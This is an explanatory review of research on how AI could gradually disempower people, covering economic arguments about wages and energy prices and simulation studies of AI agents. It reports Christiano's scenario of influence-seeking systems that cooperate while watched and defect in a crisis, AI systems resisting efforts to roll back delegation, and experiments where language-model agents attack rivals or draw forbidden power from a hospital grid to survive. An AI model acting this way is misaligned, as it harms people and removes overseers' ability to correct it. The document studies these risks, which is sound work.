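Governments have needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave even self-interested rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, since a modern economy needs educated workers and an army needs motivated soldiers. Dictators also depend on police willing to carry out orders.

AI could weaken these ties. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could do the work of police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order, and could help a government stop a protest before it grew. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to understand without AI. States, like firms, face competitive pressure to delegate to AI, because a government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that does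 not. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians relying on AI advice about which laws to pass and even about what the existing law is.

Some states already tax their people little. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by payments from abroad, usually for oil. If rulers become accountable because they need taxpayers, these governments should be less accountable than others. In *The Political Economy of Natural Resources*, Collier (2010) builds on Charles Tilly's account of how effective states emerged to argue, on theoretical grounds, that valuable natural assets can undermine both security and accountability.

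Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its reliance on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and how democratic the state already was. Relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private owners.

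The evidence that taxation is the reason is weaker. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on sales, incomes and profits were more democratic. But when Ross added taxation to the model, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%, so most of the effect probably works through something else. Government spending and military budgets each accounted for a smaller part. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, doubted that taxation there had ever led to pressure for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but the rebels had not demanded a say in government.

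The study's most serious weakness, reported in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross used a method that compares each country with its own past. Oil states might therefore differ from other states in some lasting way that has nothing to do with oil.

Later work largely answers this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites several studies that did find the effect within countries, and a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil harmful to democracy overall. Prichard, Salardi and Segal compiled new government revenue data for *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* because they thought the existing data were poor. According to Ross, they found that income from natural resources strongly helps autocracies survive.

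Sceptics such as Haber and Menaldo suspect that bad government leads to more oil extraction, rather than the reverse. Ross replies that companies avoid badly governed countries, and that rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as the developing world. If anything, this would make oil look less harmful than it is. But the effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, and *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours on average.

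On balance, oil money helps unaccountable rulers stay unaccountable. There is much less evidence that it makes accountable governments unaccountable. In Ross's 2001 model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Ross saw no discernible harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is fairly reassuring about what AI revenue would do to a rich democracy.

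Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI. Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army and ministries, so oil removed only one of the government's reasons to need them, whereas AI might remove most of those reasons. But a government funded by AI would probably tax company profits, and Ross's measure of taxation combines taxes on profits with taxes on personal income. We therefore can't tell from his results whether a state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would behave like an oil state.

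### Culture that spreads without people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and they treat these as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it. Recipes and money spread because they helped the people who used them. Harmful ideas spread too, but a belief that destroyed its community lost the people who carried it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most texts, an idea could keep spreading among them long after it stopped helping people.

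One early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies now adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney shows at most that AI systems can help preserve a pattern nobody designed.

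As in the economy, human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences for their art than before but remain marginal in the countries where they live. There is little evidence about AI's long-term effect on culture, but the effect matters because people rely on news, education and conversation to notice that something is wrong and to organise against it.

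### How a loss in one place weakens the others

Citizens who lost their wages could vote for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. This would solve the income problem, but it would also make people more dependent on the state while the state depended less on them. They might then ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, which would give officials more control over what people read. Stronger democratic controls could restrain those officials, but a government that follows public opinion closely is more exposed to whoever shapes that opinion. Each remedy relies on an institution that is under the same pressure, a pattern Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

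Companies that gain from automation can spend money to keep it. The tobacco industry influenced public policy and attitudes to smoking for decades. An industry that needed hardly any human workers would have fewer insiders to object.

But these connections can also help people. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, partly because public attitudes had changed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that influence between institutions can work for or against human interests. They show only that the usual checks could fail together. How likely this is depends on whether the pressure reaches every institution at about the same time. If courts and elections still worked well when wages collapsed, people would have years to use them.

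### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a similar loss of control with a different cause. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't show it whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to win out over the harder goals they stand for. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints might suppress them, and companies that aim for profit might manipulate customers and capture regulators.

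For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. But as the systems became more complex, these repairs would become too hard for people to reason through. People would hand them over to more trial and error, which would again select for something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and people would honestly disagree about whether AI systems were serving worse ends than shareholders or corrupt officials already do.

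The utility's agent is a small example, because the average cost of power did not show which households would go dark in a heatwave.

The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well while people are deciding which systems to keep. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, such a system might stop cooperating, most likely during a war or other crisis. This could count as an unintended takeover only if the system wanted influence as a means to some ordinary task, rather than as its final goal.

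Christiano's account assumes that developers fail at what he calls intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeed, because institutions would no longer need people. The two accounts therefore suggest different remedies. A better measure of citizens' welfare would help with Christiano's problem, but a government that could do without its citizens would have little reason to use it. Keeping people in essential jobs would preserve their bargaining power, though they could still be working toward badly chosen targets.

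They also differ on timing. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman complained that its wording led readers to overlook the use of force, even though AI systems would eventually control the armies. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow soon after the slow phase, perhaps within about a year. He also thought people would more likely than not solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

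### When delegation cannot be undone

In Sienicki and Sienicki's account of accumulated delegation, each handover may be reasonable, but together the handovers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. Because people might lose control for a time and later regain it, Sienicki and Sienicki call the result permanent disempowerment only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it.

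H_agency, which runs from 0 to 1, represents how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q_agency is the probability that people avoid losing their influence permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way. If people still overrule AI systems every day but nobody is learning to do the work without them, H_agency is high while Q_agency may be falling. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

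Suppose the utility needs 18 months to train people to schedule power by hand, and the city can manage for only a few hours without any scheduling. The managers must then keep the agent running while they hire trainees and let them practise alongside it, and switch over when the trainees are ready. This is slow and expensive, but the delegation is still reversible. Keeping a few skilled schedulers and rehearsing the switch every year would make switching back much cheaper.

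For delegation to be irreversible, something must prevent this slow rebuilding as well as a sudden switch-off. There are a few candidates:

- **Lost skills.** These are unlikely to be enough, because people can relearn a skill from records or by studying the system that replaced them. It could take a generation in some fields.
- **Rivals.** A country that spent ten years rebuilding its human workforce might fall behind countries that did not. This could last a long time, but an agreement among the rivals would end it.
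- **Lost leverage.** People whose work, taxes and military service nobody needs have little to withhold. They might all want a change and be unable to force one.
- **Resistance.** In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because they would have no alternative and the AI systems could stop them. By then, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that did not want the change.

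Only the last two could plausibly be permanent. Resistance would also turn passive loss of control into active loss, so the delegation route may end with the kind of behaviour that the resource route starts from. Lost leverage could persist without AI systems resisting, but only if somebody benefits from the arrangement and can defend it. Otherwise, even a weak public could change it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but they describe plausible mechanisms for this and do not show that people would have no way to regain control.

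### Would people notice and stop it?

Past automation made people richer on the whole, and many economists would expect the same of AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people with other, often more complex work, whereas AI could compete for the new tasks too. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from history, but it depends on the assumption that AI will eventually do nearly everything. If people remain better at some valuable work, or customers prefer a person to do it, people will keep some of their bargaining power.

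Owners and voters would also keep their legal rights, so a shareholder could still dismiss a board and a parliament could still ban a system. The usual reply is that these rights do little for people who cannot use them well. In an 80,000 Hours story, a board overrules its AI system's strategy and the share price falls because the system's plan was better. In another example, officials want to change a public service but do not understand the AI systems that run it. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers give them only the impression of having an effect.

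The deceived investors and the baffled officials have lost control in a stronger sense than the board that accepts a lower share price, because they can no longer get the result they choose. The board has still made a choice, and an owner with no competitors could go on making it. Legal ownership may also erode over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

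A more hopeful objection is that well-behaved AI assistants would warn people in time. Shulman argued similarly in 2019 that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as manipulation by social media. He therefore expected society to end up with either most of the control or almost none, and thought a long drift in between would be unstable. 80,000 Hours also lists help from advanced AI among the reasons the problem might solve itself.

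Good advice would deal with much of Christiano's first problem, since an honest assistant could explain that a target no longer measured what people cared about. It would help less with competition. In the market example, a firm's assistant could predict exactly where the industry was heading, but the firm would still fall further behind each year if it alone kept its reviewers. To change that, the assistants would have to help rival firms or governments reach agreements and check that everyone kept them. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out such help, since they recommend research into AI delegates that represent people and into tools for collective bargaining.

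That leaves the question of whether people would act together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback in their account always makes things worse, whereas real societies also push back with strikes, new political movements and policy changes. Sienicki and Sienicki say that institutions learned to manage serious hazards in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, but add that this does not settle whether institutions will adapt quickly enough to AI.

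The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and explain how automated policing might defeat it. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. Both replies are most convincing late in the process, when AI systems already do most of the work and policing, but neither explains why people would fail to act earlier, while employers and governments still needed them.

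The market example suggests one explanation, that early losses are too small to anger anyone. But people also react to what they expect. In a bank run, which Jedlička uses as an example, customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail. Similarly, workers who expected to lose their bargaining power in ten years would have a reason to use it now, even if their wages were still rising. A bank run can ruin a sound bank, though, and Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

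## Whether people could be outbid for energy, land and computing power

People could lose access to energy, land or computing power even if nobody stole anything or broke a contract. A market supplies whoever pays most, and what people can pay depends on their income, not on how badly they need something. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), mentions two precedents in which local resources went to richer people far away. Agricultural companies use most of the Colorado River's water, and nearby households sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

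### An illustrative energy bill

Suppose supporting one person takes 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, counting food, heating, transport and manufactured goods. At $0.10 per kWh, this costs $5 a day. Now suppose AI firms can earn more than $2 from each kWh they use in their data centres, and the energy supply cannot grow. They bid the price up to $2 per kWh, and the same 50 kWh costs $100.

The effect on three people depends on what they own. All the figures are invented, including the fivefold rise in dividends:

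| | Daily income before | Left after energy | Daily income afterwards | Left after energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with no savings | $80 in wages | $75 | $80 in wages | $20 short |
| Owner of shares in AI firms | $80 in dividends | $75 | $400 in dividends | $300 |
| Worker who owns a source of 50 kWh a day | $80 in wages | $80 | $80 in wages | $80 |

Shares in AI firms might not protect people from being outbid, because if many firms compete for the same scarce power, much of their profit may go to the owners of the power stations and land. A worker who owns an energy source is protected however high the price of energy rises.

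The example holds wages at $80, but AI that could raise the price of energy might also change what people earn.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker adds to output. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, uses this to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work, could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Its central equation is

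Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

Y is total output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. If AI can do any job, adding AI systems has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

To see how large the effect might be, let a = 0.6, b = 0.35 and c = 0.05, and hold technology constant:

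| Growth in labour, including AI | Wage if capital does not grow | Wage if capital grows equally | Amount of the fixed resource a day's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | falls 60% | falls 11% | falls 90% |
| 1,000 times | falls 94% | falls 29% | falls 99.9% |

The wage falls steeply if AI systems multiply faster than factories and railways, which Barnett thinks is possible in the short run. If capital keeps up, the wage falls much less. But the last column is the same in both cases, because the price of the fixed resource rises as more labour competes to use it. Better technology doesn't change that column, since it raises the wage and the resource's price by the same proportion. Technology helps only if it lets people live on less of the resource, for instance by growing food on less land.

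Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives. In the long run, however, innovation must slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. If AI can replace workers, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running the AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on other income if that happened.

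Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition in more detail in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into small tasks and let machines take over more complex ones over time. As long as there are plenty of machines and some tasks still need people, labour is scarce and well paid. If automation outpaces the building of machines, people do tasks that machines could also do, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

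They simulate four scenarios:

- With slow, steady automation, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise nearly as fast.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people, wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

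Adding a fixed resource makes the outlook for wages worse. If the resource accounts for 10% of output, wages in the slow scenario peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, even though some tasks always require people. The fixed resource lowers the return on each additional machine, so investment eventually falls behind automation. By contrast, automated research makes wages rise rapidly along with output in a separate version of the model. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually slow research too, but they don't model the two effects together, so it's unclear which would be stronger.

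Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In this model, computing power keeps growing, and AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. A worker's pay then approaches the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages are higher than before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn the old wages.

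Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power, so workers could still earn less than they do today. The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, Restrepo argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

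### What comparative advantage guarantees

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse than AI at everything. In Smith's example, the same computing power could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for an appointment means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering work, so patients see the human.

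The doctor keeps the job, but the pay depends on what the computing power could earn elsewhere. Suppose computing power became so plentiful that the amount needed for an appointment could earn only $50 elsewhere. AI could then offer the better appointment for $50, and few patients would pay a human doctor more than $10 for an appointment worth a fifth as much.

Smith doubts this would happen, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing power settles at a constant level above zero. Restrepo also explains that AI would eventually take on some essential work, because the number of human workers is limited and relying on them would hold back growth. The cost of running AI would then set the price of that work.

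Barnett objects that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. The principle shows that both sides are better off trading than not trading. Someone who earns $3 a day working for an AI firm is better off than without the job, but can't pay a $100 energy bill. Refusing to trade is a real alternative only for people who own enough land and energy to support themselves.

Smith accepts part of this. He argues that comparative advantage supports wages because a shortage of computing power limits AI but not people. Both need energy, however, so if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, AI's owners might bid its price up beyond what people could afford.

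A simple calculation shows how the two views fit together. Suppose AI can do a day's human work using 10 kWh of energy and hardware that costs $60 a day to rent. If energy costs P dollars per kWh, an employer will pay a person at most 60 + 10P dollars a day, and the person's own energy costs 50P dollars a day.

| Hardware rental per day | Highest wage with energy at $0.10 | Highest wage with energy at $2 | Energy price above which the wage no longer covers 50 kWh |
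|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $61 | $80 | $1.50 |
| $6 | $7 | $26 | $0.15 |

Wages are safer when hardware is expensive and energy is cheap. Cheaper AI can therefore make workers more vulnerable even if the price of energy stays the same. A chip shortage makes workers less vulnerable, but it also raises the price of computing power for households and small firms.

Smith suggests that hardware will stay expensive because the cost of building a chip factory doubles roughly every four years. Korinek and Suh are less sure. They expect computing power to earn very high returns at first but to become as ordinary as other capital, perhaps after a long time, because people can build more chips and chip factories. In the 2026 repost, Smith recommends some limit on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

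### Horses after the engine

Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers still fell sharply. Smith points out that calories were getting cheaper, so food was not the main problem. Horses also took up urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both became more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but that no economic law ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above some threshold.

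The comparison with horses shows that remaining useful is not enough to secure a living. It is much weaker as a forecast, because horses could not vote and owned nothing, so all the gains from motor vehicles went to others. Their owners also decided how many of them to breed. Many people own homes, land or shares, and they can vote for governments that tax and regulate. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before large numbers of people starve.

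This protection depends on governments continuing to answer to voters. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe case in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. People without property would then be much closer to the position of the horses.

Another difference between people and horses is that people may prefer to buy some services from one another. A host on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a difficulty with this in a 2026 conversation with the economist Alex Imas. People would want a human barista or ballerina, but they would also buy machine-made goods, while machines would not pay human baristas. Money would keep leaving the human part of the economy unless people received it back as owners or through the state.

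### Who owns what becomes scarce

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments. They run a company that works on automating labour, so they have a stake in this view. The argument is sound for people with substantial investments, but many have none. According to Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell expects cheap houses to gain little from automation, because most of their value comes from the building or from being near other people. For comparison, the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

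Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, gives a formula for how ownership affects access to a scarce good such as land. Once people have bought the automated goods they want, each person's share of the scarce good is

(1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership.

Purchasing power here excludes income from the scarce good, and δ is the fraction of remaining spending that goes on that good. If δ is one half, someone with average purchasing power who owns none of the scarce good gets half the average share of it. Someone who has no purchasing power and owns none of the good gets none of it, however cheap everything else has become.

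Redistribution could change this result. In the energy example, suppose the total supply is 100 kWh per person per day, and AI uses half of it and people use the rest. When the price rises from $0.10 to $2, the owners of energy receive an extra $190 a day for each person in the population. If the government took half of this in tax and shared it equally, everyone would get $95 a day, which equals the increase in their energy bill. The revenue would rise with the price, so the payments would grow as energy bills did.

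Such a tax works well for resources that nobody can make more of, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of land. It works less well for new power stations, since investors may not build them if the government takes the profit. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore stress the difference between income from fixed resources and the ordinary return that investors need. They also recommend preparing early, with public investment funds or schemes that give everyone a stake in AI companies.

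Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. This could happen because a few owners already have all they want and reinvest everything, or because AI systems accumulate resources to serve their goals. Taxes on wages and household spending would then miss most of the economy.

In one model, a single AI entity owns all the capital and spends some of the output on its own purposes. The government takes a fixed fraction of the rest each year for people to live on. Taking more now leaves less to grow. Under simple assumptions, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and comes to about 4% a year. People could live very well on 4% of an enormous economy. But the calculation assumes that a government can tax an entity that owns everything, which would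 be hardest for a state that no longer depended on its citizens.

Trammell also argues that countries would find it hard to tax AI capital without an international agreement, because capital can move. If investments earn 5% a year, an owner who puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. If they earn 100%, this takes a year. Land cannot move, but Trammell notes that natural resources earn only around 5% of world income, so taxing them would raise too little to prevent extreme inequality. Preventing hunger would take much less, and the share of income going to land and energy would probably be higher if they became scarce enough to price people out.

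### Whether resources are becoming scarcer

Natural resources' 5% share of income would probably be rising if the world were already running short of land and energy. Trammell reports few signs of this and expects the share to stay low for a long time, although it could eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. However, a global average can hide local shortages, since cheap land in Montana doesn't help a town elsewhere whose power grid is at capacity.

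How long a shortage lasts depends on what causes it. If companies can build new power stations that supply energy at $0.15 per kWh, the price cannot stay at $2 once enough of them are running. People might still face years of high prices while companies get permits, build the stations and connect them to the grid. Land and some minerals are harder to replace, though better technology can reduce how much of them each person needs.

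Falling AI costs could raise or lower the price of energy. If a data centre can do the same work with half the energy, each task draws less electricity from the grid. But each kWh then produces twice as much work, so the data centre's operator can pay more for electricity unless competition lowers the price of the work. Customers may also buy much more AI once it is cheap.

In Song's model, automation raises the total rent on a scarce good only if total spending on automated goods falls, which depends on how much more people buy as prices drop. Suppose an economy has resources worth 100 and spends 40 on automated goods, leaving 60 for other uses. If automated goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, spending on them falls to 20. That leaves 80 for other uses, and rent on the scarce good rises by a third. If people instead buy twenty times as many, spending rises to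 80, which leaves only 20, and rent falls by two thirds.

Song concludes that AI does not always make land and other resources more expensive. But in Song's model, producing automated goods does not use up the scarce good, and only people bid for it. The model does not cover a data centre and a household competing for the same electricity, so it does not settle whether AI firms could outbid people for energy.

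*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that AI has so far had little visible effect on the labour market as a whole. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share of American income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive jobs, such as management and office work, end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could threaten those other jobs. It also doesn't separate computing power from other capital, so it can't show whether people are losing access to computing power.

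Prices for electricity and memory chips would be more direct evidence, but they can rise for reasons other than AI. Fuel costs, weather, grid repairs and demand from other industries also affect household electricity bills, and a factory closure can raise chip prices. To separate these causes, Song suggests looking for sudden changes in the cost of AI that are unrelated to local conditions, and comparing what happens to scarce resources in different cities or cloud-computing regions. If electricity became more expensive mainly where AI use had jumped, and new supply did not bring the price back down, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was pricing people out.

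## Simulations of AI agents competing for scarce resources

Some AI agents attack or steal when a simulated world runs short of what they need. Others share, or mismanage the supply until it runs out. Researchers use simulations because nobody can run such an experiment on a real economy. The simulations mainly test whether agents tend to take what others need, which is one condition for a takeover by acquiring resources. They can't show whether an agent could keep what it took once people objected.

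### Learning to remove a rival

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a game called Gathering for their 2017 paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which earn a reward of 1 each and grow back after a while. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hits earn no reward, so firing can benefit an agent only by helping it collect more apples. The researchers trained the agents by trial and error for 40 million steps.

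Agents fired often where apples grew back slowly and much less where apples were plentiful. They also fired more when a removed agent stayed out longer, which gave the other more time to collect apples alone. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) compares the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do so than if neither does.

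Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack. They already had as many apples as they could use, so removing a rival would not have helped them.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by hunting together, agents with larger networks were more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents with larger networks learned the harder skill in each game, so the results don't show that capability makes agents aggressive in general.

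Like the hide-and-seek agents that took ramps away from their opponents, these agents learned to deprive a rival of resources only because it helped them. But nothing in their training discouraged this, whereas developers train today's models to respect other people's interests.

### A grid with no food

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including stories about starvation and murder, and they receive the rules of a simulated world in a written prompt. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents based on eight such models on a 30×30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to create a new agent, and it gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source. Agents can also give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, though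 it did include the rule that agents die if they run out of energy.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy to the other agent in 83.3% of trials.

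An agent with 20 units of energy could survive at most 20 steps. Killing the other agent could extend that by roughly 20 steps, but the attacker would still die because the grid had no energy source. The agents couldn't know there was no source, since they saw only the cells around them. In many trials, the two searched together until both died.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they probably come from only six trials per model. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, even in their appendix, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations they report also fit six trials. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of its six trials. A model that attacks in a fifth of trials would have about a one in four chance of not attacking in any of six, so the five models with no recorded attacks might still attack in some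 trials.

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way. According to the paper's results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when the sentence was added, but the paper's text describes the opposite.

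Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the path crossed poison that the prompt called deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial but averaged only 6.7 steps of progress, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. This suggests that an agent counted as compliant if it walked into the poison, even if it didn't reach the treasure.

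The result shows that some agents will drop a task to avoid dying, but it is weaker evidence of a survival instinct, because an agent that expects the poison to kill it may also expect to fail at the task. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either prompt.

Other simulated worlds have produced less violence, or at least no clear link between violence and scarcity. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) deducted energy from five small models for all the text they generated and switched off any agent that ran out. Agents could earn more energy by answering exam questions. When the researchers added a way to sabotage others that used little energy, agents rarely used it, though some gave their rivals self-serving advice. Agents instructed to maximise the group's energy sometimes sacrificed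 their own survival to revive others.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world of 16 agents in which there were fewer attacks when agents needed more resources to stay alive. Two runs with low upkeep had 76 and 85 attacks, and one run with three times the upkeep had 39. Fewer agents survived at the higher upkeep, so the number of attacks per living agent may have stayed the same or even risen.

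One possible reason for the difference is that agents in the Energy Society could always earn more by working, while in the two-agent test the only energy in reach belonged to the other agent.

### A power grid that hospitals need

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which agents can harm people outside the game. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and here the prompt does make survival their primary goal. Each turn uses one unit of power. Agents can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or take 10 units from a city grid. According to the prompt, the grid powers hospitals and homes, so using it harms people and is forbidden.

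When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds another 10 units, exactly enough for all four agents to draw the 2.5 they lack and survive without using the grid. But if two agents each draw the maximum of 5, the battery is empty for the other two. In the two easier settings, agents start with 15 or 30 units and already have enough to survive.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs for each model in each setting. These make up 330 of their 570 runs, and the rest tested ways to improve the agents' conduct. Scarcity produced a statistically significant change in five models, which the table compares with Claude 3.5 Haiku:

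| Model | Violations per run, starting with 30 units | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Agents that survived when starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

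The differences between models are much larger than the effect of scarcity. Four of the five models broke the rule many times even when they had plenty. Four o4-mini agents needed 50 units between them and started with 120 (30 each), yet they took another 266 from the grid in an average run.

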